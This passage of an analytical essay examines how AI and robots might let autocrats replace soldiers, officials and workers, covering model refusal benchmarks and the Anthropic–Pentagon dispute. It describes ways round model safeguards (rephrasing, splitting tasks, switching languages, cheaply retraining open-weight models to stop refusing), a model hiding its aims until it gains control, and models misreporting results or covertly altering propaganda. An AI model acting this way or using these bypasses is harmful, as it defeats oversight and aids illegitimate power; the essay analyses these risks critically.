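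If all the robots in a city ran the same program, one flaw could stop them all at once, whereas soldiers mutiny one unit at a time. The government has advantages over attackers, including more chips and the power to cut off the internet while keeping its own network running. But it would have to keep finding and fixing flaws for as long as it relied on the robots, so this part of the threshold rises as hacking improves.

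Sabotage can be much simpler, such as blocking a road, cutting a cable, throwing paint over a camera or setting fire to a charging station. People can also refuse to do repairs. Ukrainian units have trouble getting spare parts for their ground robots, including parts from China, and need specialists who understand a dozen different designs, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*. A ruler can watch and pay a workshop of twelve mechanics far more easily than a battalion of several hundred soldiers. But the mechanics would be harder to replace than the soldiers were, and each could do more damage. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition would be smaller, and its members would know how much the ruler needed them.

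The population is unlikely to keep pace when a city crowd confronts armed machines for a single day. It has a much better chance in a long conflict in which those resisting are armed, have somewhere to hide and can get parts from across a border.

### How near the thresholds are

| Task | What sets the threshold | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding a building | Little changes from year to year | Reached, with people on call and regular servicing |
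| Dispersing a crowd | Mostly how many deaths the ruler will accept | Reached with about one operator per drone |
| Arresting a person | Dexterity and judgement at close quarters | Not reached |
| Holding a city | Arrests, repairs and the residents' resistance | Far off |
| Fighting an army | The enemy's machines | No fixed threshold |

The two tasks within reach are the ones that decide an uprising. Hasina still had police who would shoot. On her last day she needed something to block the roads to her residence, and a few hundred armed drones with hand-picked operators might have done it. They would have killed a great many people, and nobody knows whether the crowds would have kept coming. To survive a refusal, a ruler only has to replace enough of the army to do what is needed that day. Needing so small a force could also help plotters, since a few battalions have often been enough for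 a coup.

Everyday rule depends on the harder tasks, such as making arrests. Forethought wrote in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible that AI would surpass human experts within five or ten years. Robots may take longer, because roads, doors and people who fight back are hard to simulate, and factories need time to build the machines. Once someone produces a robot that can make an arrest, a ruler who lags behind will probably be able to buy it a few years later, although it may not obey its new owner. Until rulers have such robots, one might use machines to take control overnight and still need thousands of police officers to come to work the next morning.

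## Replacing officials and workers

A ruler with loyal police, or with machines in their place, still needs officials and workers, because fear alone will not get work such as drafting a budget done. AI could eventually do some of their work. Long before then, it could help the ruler identify those who are obstructing orders.

### Watching officials

Ministers rarely know what their officials are doing. When a file is late, they may not be able to tell whether the case is hard, the office is short of staff, or somebody is quietly stalling. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that this ignorance helps protect democracy because officials whom politicians cannot fully observe have some freedom to resist abuses of power. AI is reducing that freedom. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI tools can combine records from once-separate systems,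 so leaders can find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

Some of this takes little more than arithmetic. Suppose a permit takes ten days on average, and individual permits typically vary by about ten days either way. One late permit could easily be chance, but the average of 100 permits normally varies by only about one day, so an official who averages 15 days over 100 permits is almost certainly not just unlucky. In a ministry of 20,000 officials, flagging everyone who averages more than 13 days over 100 permits would produce about 27 false alarms.

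An official who resists by delaying work might still have a good excuse, such as a run of difficult cases. To check, a supervisor used to have to read the files. Now the supervisor can easily have a language model read them and compare them with other officials' files, which makes delay much riskier.

Officials are also easier to watch than the public. The government knows who they are, owns the computers they work on and can make them hand over their phones. Searching a city of a million for ten secret organisers produces a long list of innocent people, but a search for obstruction in a ministry starts with a short staff list and a record of what each person was supposed to do.

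China tried using software to catch corrupt officials well before language models. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a system called Zero Trust, which compared officials' property, family ties and spending across more than 150 government databases. It had caught 8,721 officials in 30 counties and cities since 2012, for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Several local governments then stopped using it, partly because officials disliked it. So the technology was good enough to catch them, but the central government had not made local leaders keep it running.

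In February 2025 the US government told federal employees to email a list of five things they had done in the past week. NBC News reported that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team planned to put the answers through an AI system to help decide whose jobs were necessary. In April, Reuters reported that political appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Musk's team was using AI to look for messages hostile to Musk or President Trump. The agency said it did not use AI to make staffing decisions.

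If Nagawa is right, officials could lose much of their independence years before AI can do their jobs, because finding the person who delayed an order is easier than carrying out the order. Even a ruler whose AI is well behind the frontier could use it to control officials in this way.

However, monitoring works much better against a few people than against all of them. Wolfgang Kapp already knew that Berlin's civil servants were ignoring him, and he had nobody to replace them with. Monitoring is more useful early in a refusal, when a handful of officials take the risk and the rest wait to see what happens to those few. If the ruler removes them within a day, the others may never join in.

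Officials can also obey in unhelpful ways. They can follow every rule to the letter, which slows most offices down badly, or improve whatever number the software tracks, much as local officials may hide unrest from the central government. Fear of the software may stop officials from resisting, but it will also make them reluctant to report that a policy has failed, so the ruler may get no warning of trouble.

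In many countries a minister cannot dismiss a civil servant without a reason that courts will accept. Where disloyalty is not such a reason, knowing who is disloyal is less useful. Nagawa thinks these protections need updating because their drafters assumed that politicians could find out much less about officials.

### What AI can do in an office

A ruler who wants to dismiss large numbers of disobedient officials needs something that can do their work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software, and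 that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

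If the horizon keeps doubling at that pace, then when the leading model's horizon is 27 hours, a model three months behind has a horizon of about 15 hours and one eight months behind has about six. For a ministry that needs AI only for paperwork, even the eight-month gap only delays when it gets a capable enough model.

Officials' jobs are protected because their work is often hard to check, not because their tasks are long, since very little government paperwork takes anyone 27 hours. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which is similarly hard to check, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

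Epoch AI tested something closer to replacing an office's staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the organisation's regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count that as a failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work.

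A careless manager might miss mistakes like these. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding. Still, Hong and colleagues had to drop the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. Epoch AI has partly automated that task in its own work.

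*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest, with an average of 82 per cent. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor would have at analysing a data centre.

Companies' own records also suggest that tests overstate what the models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of task length based on METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly wrong, but it seems safer to conclude only that real offices are messier than tests and that AI needs more supervision there.

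### What happened when governments used it

Governments have started giving AI tools to their staff, with mixed results. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and, by their own estimates, saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own smaller trial and found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Copilot users wrote up meetings faster, but they did some spreadsheet work more slowly and less accurately than colleagues without it.

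Consult, a narrower British tool that sorts public responses to government proposals into themes, did better. In 2025 officials tried it on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and it produced nearly the same themes as people who read the replies. Sorting replies suits AI because an official can check a sample, and one misfiled reply has little effect on the overall themes.

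AI tools have done worse where the work needed judgement and nobody checked the results properly. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Musk's team had used AI to pick which US Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool read only the opening pages of each contract and valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth about $35,000. The same year, the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund for a report written with the help of AI that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

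Cuts have also outpaced automation. The US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced in April 2026 that it would automate a million hours of work a year, having lost nearly 40 per cent of its staff since October 2024, according to TRANSCEND Media Service (2026). That is the work of about 480 full-time employees, or about a tenth of the jobs lost from a workforce of roughly 12,000. Since this is only a plan, it isn't evidence that AI can do even that much.

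Lawmakers use AI too. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* mentions a law written entirely by AI that passed in Brazil in 2023, and a model that the French government built to help parliament deal with amendments. Drafting is a small part of lawmaking, though, and elected officials still voted.

All these governments answer to courts, auditors and newspapers. A ruler who doesn't can accept far more mistakes, which lowers the threshold for replacing officials. Even a democracy can tolerate bad automation for years. From 2015 Australia used a crude formula to do the work of many officials in claiming money back from people on benefits. It treated their yearly income as if they had earned it evenly through the year. The government kept using it until a court case in 2019, and then agreed to repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts.

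Some of those officials might have noticed that a particular claim was absurd. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* argues that tools that apply statistical patterns mishandle unusual cases and make it harder to know who is responsible for a decision. These are faults to a citizen, but a ruler may not mind them. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not take bribes, build up power of their own or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

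Officials also use their judgement to do useful things that rule-makers did not foresee, and a ruler who automates that judgement loses this benefit. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) examine how AGI could upset the balance between a strong state and a free society, and treat the automation of such judgements as one route to a despotic state. They also describe the opposite danger, that people and organisations with powerful AI make the state look useless and it loses its authority. A government might cause this itself by replacing competent officials with poor software.

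In December 2026, a ruler could probably replace many of the people who sort, summarise, translate and draft, if someone reviews the output. Few officials who make contested decisions could be replaced without a noticeable fall in quality. But if monitoring keeps nine in ten of a ministry's officials obedient, AI has to do only the work of the tenth, and the other nine know that it could do more next year.

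### The intelligence curse

A ruler with an obedient civil service still needs workers to tax. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could remove this need too, and that rulers and companies would then lose their main reason to invest in ordinary people. The name comes from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with worse governments. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same argument about states.

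The argument begins with the claim that rulers look after people because they need their labour and taxes. There is a good deal of historical evidence for this. In Britain, army doctors turned away many volunteers for the Boer War because of poor health, and Parliament approved free school meals in 1906 and medical inspections for schoolchildren in 1907. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education to build up their economies and democracy followed about two generations later.

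The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has found that many governments set up mass primary schooling before they were democracies, often after a rebellion, to teach children to obey. A ruler who pays for schools for that reason will still have it when AI does the work, and might keep the schools open but have them teach less.

Drago and Laine's argument then depends on AI supplying the labour and the taxes instead. The Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures the labour part fairly directly. It takes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and counts how often an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 per cent when the index came out in 2025. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 per cent, a sixfold rise, but its work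 still falls short on about five projects in six. The index also covers only work that can be sent as a file, which excludes the work of nurses, builders and electricians.

Replacing workers' taxes with revenue from AI is harder than replacing their labour in one respect. Oil lies under the ruler's own territory, but an AI model may belong to a foreign company and run on chips in another country. If AI rented from a Californian company replaces a country's workers, their government loses the tax on their wages, while the profits are taxable elsewhere. To benefit, a ruler must own the AI, run an open-weight model on domestic chips, or be able to tax the AI's owner. Many governments that could easily use AI to watch their officials could not do any of these things today.

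In the last step, rulers no longer need people's labour, so they have less incentive to treat them well and act accordingly. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that earns its money from AI to face weaker consequences for ignoring voters and taking away civil liberties. But rulers also have other reasons to treat people well. Elected politicians want votes, some rulers care about their people, and most fear a revolt. These reasons would outlast the need for labour, at least for a while. They are weaker if the ruler also has machines that can put down a revolt, so replacing both officials and workers is more dangerous than replacing either alone.

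Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then automate increasingly senior jobs. If so, young people would lose their bargaining power before their parents did, and a government could lose interest in training people long before it stopped needing experienced workers.

### The comparison with oil states

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government depends less on its citizens' work, since most of their revenue already comes from oil, which few citizens help produce. Researchers call them rentier states, after people who live on rent. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that a state becomes less responsive to its citizens when it needs them less.

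In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income. He suggested that oil revenue allows low taxes and generous spending, which reduce the demand for a say in government, that it pays for security forces, and that people in oil economies are less likely to move into jobs that give workers influence.

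Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. Countries differ in many ways besides oil, and a poor country with weak institutions may rely on oil because it has failed to develop other industries. They therefore followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no sign that it became less democratic as its oil income grew. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect of oil had changed in the 1970s. Until then foreign companies took much of the profit. After governments nationalised the industry, they found, oil did make a country less likely to become democratic.

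If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of automation on a ruler's dependence on citizens turns on whether the ruler receives the money it generates. Because foreign AI can be hard to tax, a country might become highly automated without its government gaining anything it could use to free itself from its citizens.

Oil money might do more to keep a ruler's generals loyal than to keep the public quiet. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in 2015 that oil income helped dictatorships survive mainly by making it less likely that another dictatorship would replace them. Oil income also raised military spending, which may have discouraged coups.

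Citizens' lives in oil states vary widely. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it put the profits into a fund for the public. In Equatorial Guinea, one family has ruled since independence in 1968, and much of the population stayed poor through an oil boom. Gulf monarchies give citizens secure jobs and free services without letting them choose the government. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia promised about $130 billion in new spending on housing, wages and benefits.

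The Saudi government did not need its citizens' taxes, so it presumably paid them because it was afraid of them. An AI-funded ruler might also pay people to stay content, and with enough growth the payments could be generous. But people would lose the power to insist on them. If the ruler later decided that police were cheaper than benefits, there would be no economic pressure to keep paying.

Oil and AI also differ in ways that make the comparison less reassuring. Oil replaced part of the state's income but left almost every other kind of work to people, so oil states still need teachers, doctors and drivers, many of them from abroad. AI could compete with all of these workers. Oil prices also collapse from time to time, forcing rulers to ask their subjects for money, and nobody knows whether AI income would collapse too.

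### When a strike stops mattering

A government could ignore a general strike if it got enough of its income from AI. How much is enough depends on what it has to pay for and on how much of the AI economy can run without the strikers. The numbers in this example are invented.

A government normally takes in $100 billion a year. Some of it, W, comes from workers, through taxes on their pay and on what they buy. The rest, A, comes from AI, through taxes on its owners or the profits of state companies. To stay in power, the government must spend $50 billion a year on soldiers, police, essential officials and debts. Then 80 per cent of workers go on strike. The strike also cuts the AI income by a fraction d, since the companies need technicians, power and customers. While it lasts, the government's income, as a yearly rate, is:

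income = 0.2 × W + (1 − d) × A

| Share of normal income from AI | AI income unaffected (d = 0) | AI income falls by 20% | AI income falls by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $28 billion | $26 billion | $24 billion |
| 25% | $40 billion | $35 billion | $30 billion |
| 50% | $60 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| 75% | $80 billion | $65 billion | $50 billion |
| 90% | $92 billion | $74 billion | $56 billion |

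If the AI economy can run without the strikers, the government can pay its essential bills indefinitely once AI supplies 37.5 per cent of its normal income. That threshold rises to 50 per cent if the strike cuts AI income by a fifth, and to 75 per cent if it cuts AI income by two-fifths. If the strike halves AI income, even a government that normally gets almost no income from workers would fall just short.

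So the share of revenue matters less than it seems, and the people who keep the data centres running matter more. Iran's oil workers were in a similar position in 1978, when about 37,000 of them went on strike and cut production from around 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The strike badly damaged the Shah's government months before it fell. A ruler who lived on AI income would have good reason to pay such workers very well, watch them closely and automate their jobs first.

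Savings also help a ruler outlast a strike. With 10 per cent of its income from AI and d = 0, the government is short by $22 billion a year, so a reserve of $11 billion would last six months. With 25 per cent, the shortfall is $10 billion a year and the same reserve would last 13 months, longer than most strikers could go without pay.

Real governments are still near the top of the table. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of revenue, and taxes on goods and services about a third. Much of that comes out of wages. But people could lose the power to strike before government revenue changes much, because someone whose job has gone to a machine has no work to withhold.

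### Poorer than its rivals

A ruler who relies on second-rate AI to run the economy will probably end up poorer than rivals who have the best. Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states first among the pressures to adopt AI. If being poorer than rivals weakens a ruler at home, then domestic control would require having the best AI after all, or at least something close to it.

How much poorer a lagging country is depends on whether its lag stays constant. If AI makes economies grow by 10 per cent a year and one country is always a year behind, it is always about 9 per cent poorer than the leader. If growth were 30 per cent a year, it would be about 23 per cent poorer. These gaps are large, but they don't widen, and the follower still gets richer every year. The money to pay its soldiers, police and pensioners depends on its own output.

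Some rulers have kept control even after their countries fell far behind. South Korea's economy is now around sixty times the size of North Korea's, but the Kim family still governs the North, partly by keeping its people from leaving or learning much about the South. East Germany lost about three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Many of them were young and skilled, so comparison with a richer neighbour weakened the state until it closed the border.

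The Soviet Union is the best evidence for the objection. By the 1980s its leaders knew that they were falling behind the West in technology, and Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship and party control partly in the hope of catching up. The leadership lost control of the reforms, and the state broke up in 1991. Historians disagree about how much weight to give economic decline, but the leadership's decision to compete led it to loosen control. A ruler content to stay behind could have kept the old system going for longer, though probably not forever.

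Gorbachev thought that a modern economy needed people who could speak and organise more freely. If AI can supply those people's skills, a ruler may be able to modernise without giving anybody more freedom.

A shortage of chips could be a more serious obstacle than the quality of models. Watching 20,000 officials takes little computing power, but replacing ten million workers would take a great deal. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China. A government elsewhere might have a model that can do a clerk's job but too few chips to replace most of its clerks. Those clerks and other workers would keep their leverage longer than people in the richer countries, even though their government could already read their email.

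## Whose orders the AI follows

An AI system's capability does not determine its obedience, which is whether it carries out its holder's orders, including illegal ones. A weaker model may misunderstand orders more often, but developers can train both weak and strong models to refuse them. A government gains nothing from an AI's ability to read its clerks' email if the AI refuses to do so, and the most capable system available may therefore be one that a ruler cannot use.

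### Refusals, contracts and laws

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests. The refusals are then part of the model's files, so they work wherever the model runs, even if the company isn't monitoring it. But users can sometimes get round them by rephrasing a request or splitting a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces, and anyone who has the files can retrain the model not to refuse.

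A supplier can also set limits in its contract, but these don't stop the model from doing anything. They work only if the supplier finds out about a breach and the customer fears the consequences. When the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can look for misuse and close the account, as Anthropic did with the consultant in Mali. It usually can't do this when the customer runs the model on its own machines.

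Laws limit both the AI's supplier and the government, though the government can change them. They can also require an AI to refuse requests when refusing serves a ruler's interests. China, for example, requires AI companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models by changing one feature of a request at a time. Chinese models refused the same political request far more often when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, even when the request was for a peaceful rally supporting the government. These models may therefore help the police in China but refuse to help a dissident there plan a march.

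Liu and colleagues cannot show that Chinese law caused the pattern, because models from different countries also differ in their training data and methods. But the pattern resembles Chinese censorship. Earlier research found that censors target posts that could bring people together more than posts that only complain. They leave many complaints online, where the leadership can see what people are unhappy about. The models also refused some requests involving such complaints, so a ruler who relied on them would learn less about ordinary discontent.

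### Developers' rules on seizing power

Anthropic has the more explicit rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. They hope that where AI does the work of people like soldiers, Claude's refusals can preserve the check on power that human refusals provide.

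Claude has to judge whether an attempt to gain power is illegitimate. Askell and colleagues suggest considering whether the person is using methods widely seen as fair, such as winning elections, or is using fraud and coercion. They also suggest considering whether courts or a free press could still hold the person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. Claude is separately banned from helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and no instruction can override this ban. These rules apply to the Claude models on general sale, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit them.

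OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the company's rules for its models, prohibited using them for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, its models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That would make it harder for a ruler to predict whether a model will carry out a borderline order.

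### How often models refuse

Written rules matter only if training makes models follow them. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests for help with gaining or shifting power, none of which mentioned illegal or harmful means. Another AI model judged whether each answer gave significant help.

On average the models refused 3 per cent of requests to help the user gain power without taking it from anyone, and 24 per cent of requests to help the user take it from somebody else. They refused 14 per cent of requests to take power from one person and 41 per cent of requests to take it from a whole society, so even in those cases they helped more often than not.

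The differences between models matter more to a ruler than the average refusal rate, because a ruler whose first choice refuses can try another. The most cautious model refused about 35 per cent of all requests and the least cautious about 1 per cent, counting a set of requests unrelated to power. Martorell and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between American and Chinese models.

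They also found that the odds of refusing power-shifting requests roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. That could hinder a government that had one AI system pass orders to another, unless the first system pretended to be a person.

The figures for real seizures of power could be higher or lower. Models would probably refuse openly criminal plans more often, but a persistent user might get help after a first refusal. Martorell and colleagues tested the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary check on eight models, switching it on made them refuse less often. Liu and colleagues report that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to trick.

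Some models comply badly instead of refusing. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) asked 17 models to help spread claims taken from more than 2,100 real influence operations by authoritarian states. Most did so at least some of the time. Some toned the claims down while appearing to cooperate, and others made the claims worse by inventing details.

### Anthropic and the US Department of War

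The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, since March 2025. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the contract terms allowed offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

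In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written to address some kinds of surveillance that AI made possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in a meeting with Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created with foreign sabotage in mind. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

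The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. Departments that relied on Claude got six months to replace it. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the deal's safety measures were "safety theater".

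Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising it. The department had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not do so once the department was running the model, and could not see what users asked Claude.

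The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed about the other designation. In April it declined to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the risk of financial harm to one company mattered less than the military's control over its AI suppliers during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

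Those refusals were separate from the contract terms. In the one incident that Lin's order describes, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. By contrast, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its ban on mass surveillance.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to agree, because they have reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November, so the military remains barred from using Claude.

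The contract limits were worth fighting over only because the department wanted permission. A leader planning to seize power could have accepted the terms and ignored them. Anthropic's refusal also did not leave the government without AI, since Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. One company's refusal denies a government a capability only if no other supplier's model is good enough for the job. That is much more likely when the government needs the best model in the world than when it needs one that can read its citizens' email.

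### A better model or a more obedient one

A ruler could rent a frontier model that may refuse orders, or download an open-weight model three to eight months behind and retrain it to comply. Retraining can be cheap. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed nearly all refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

If the frontier model refuses a share r of orders and succeeds at a share p of the rest, while the open-weight model accepts everything and succeeds at a share q, then the frontier model gets more done only if:

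(1 − r) × p > q

Suppose a frontier model completes 90 per cent of the orders it accepts, while an open-weight model accepts every order and completes 75 per cent. The frontier model is then the better choice only if it refuses fewer than about 17 per cent of orders. At the 41 per cent refusal rate that Martorell and colleagues found for taking power from a society, it would complete about 53 orders in 100, compared with 75 for the open-weight model.

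Refusals disrupt an operation more when its steps depend on one another. If an operation has 20 steps and the model has a 5 per cent chance of refusing each one, the model will complete all of them only 36 per cent of the time. People could do the refused steps themselves, but they might also refuse, or tell others about the operation.

| Use | Better choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading messages and writing files on citizens | Open-weight | Older models are already good enough |
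| Looking for officials who stall | Open-weight | Good enough, and no outsider sees the results |
| Sorting petitions and drafting letters | Either | Few refusals |
| Directing armed drones against a crowd | Open-weight | One refusal could cost the ruler power |
| Making contested decisions in place of officials | Frontier, if it complies | Weaker models make more mistakes |
| Protecting government systems from hackers | Frontier | Attackers keep improving |
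| Spying on and hacking a rival state | Frontier | The rival keeps improving |

Open-weight models are better for most of the work of controlling a population, while frontier models are better for most of the work against opponents who also upgrade. Suppliers may also object less to work against such opponents. Anthropic's contract, for example, allowed the Pentagon to hack foreign systems but prohibited mass surveillance at home.

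A ruler can also use both, as the consultant in Mali did. The daily spying ran on other models, so it did not need approval from Claude or Anthropic, and closing the consultant's account did not stop it.

### When the ruler cannot trust the model

Retraining a model to stop refusing orders does not make it loyal to the ruler, so it will also obey a colonel or a hacker who gains access. Someone else could have secretly trained it to serve them.

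Unreliability is easier to tolerate in office work than in the use of force. If a model tones down propaganda or misfiles a report, an official may notice in time, but a model that controls weapons may make a mistake when nobody has time to check.

Robots could all disobey at once, just as one flaw could stop them all. Suppose a ruler has 10,000 guards, and each has a 1 per cent chance of disobeying in a crisis, whatever the others do. About 100 would disobey and 9,900 would obey. If the ruler replaces them with 10,000 machines that all make the same choice, there is a 99 per cent chance that every machine obeys and a 1 per cent chance that none does. Over 30 crises, there is about a 26 per cent chance that all the machines disobey in at least one of them. Real guards influence each other and real machines face different situations, so the contrast would be less sharp, but a ruler would still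 have reason to keep some human guards.

Testing gives a ruler only limited assurance that an AI will obey. At a hearing in May, the appeals judges worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and one called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government later conceded before Lin that this was also true of other companies' models. A ruler can test a model on thousands of ordinary orders, but an order to fire on a crowd in the capital is rare, and a model with aims of its own might behave well until it had enough control to pursue them. By then the ruler might have dismissed the people who could have stopped it. Rulers who take this risk seriously will keep more soldiers and officials than they would need if the AI were reliable, and those people will keep some of their leverage.

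### People outside the supplier's country

Some critics object that developers' rules mainly protect people in the developers' own countries. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports this objection, because the surveillance limit that Anthropic defended covered only Americans. A rule of "all lawful uses" would not help foreigners much either, since US law gives them far less protection from American surveillance than it gives citizens. Foreign suppliers can also help a ruler directly. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that technicians from the Chinese company Huawei had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

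Trained refusals do not show the same bias. When Martorell and colleagues varied the nationalities in their requests, average refusal rates changed by less than two percentage points, and the models were slightly more willing to help take power from Americans than to help Americans take it from others. Language made a bigger difference within individual models. Most refused noticeably more often in some languages than in others, with no common pattern across models. An official who speaks several languages could therefore look for the one in which a model refuses least.

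A small country that rents a commercial model may face more refusals than the Pentagon did, because it gets the ordinary version with all the safeguards. Its citizens lose that protection if the government switches to an open-weight model and retrains it.

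## Coups and struggles between factions

A ruler with an obedient AI model can still be threatened by generals, who can download the same model. Generals, ministers and intelligence chiefs often have analysts, armed guards and a software budget, and their staff may run the ruler's systems. Crowds rarely have any of these advantages. Opponents inside the government are therefore the most likely to keep pace with the ruler.

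The ratio formula gives a ruler only an even chance against a general of equal strength, so the ruler needs a lead over the general to do better. How far both of them are behind the frontier doesn't matter unless a foreign government gets involved.

### How a few battalions can take a country

In September 1969, about 70 Libyan officers and soldiers, most of them from the signals corps, overthrew King Idris while he was abroad. The rest of the army hardly fought. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write in Forethought's report on coups that plotters have succeeded with "just a few battalions" when they could stop other forces from intervening.

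Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), explains how so few soldiers can win. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Officers don't want to shoot their comrades or end up on the losing side. Other scholars had treated a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants.

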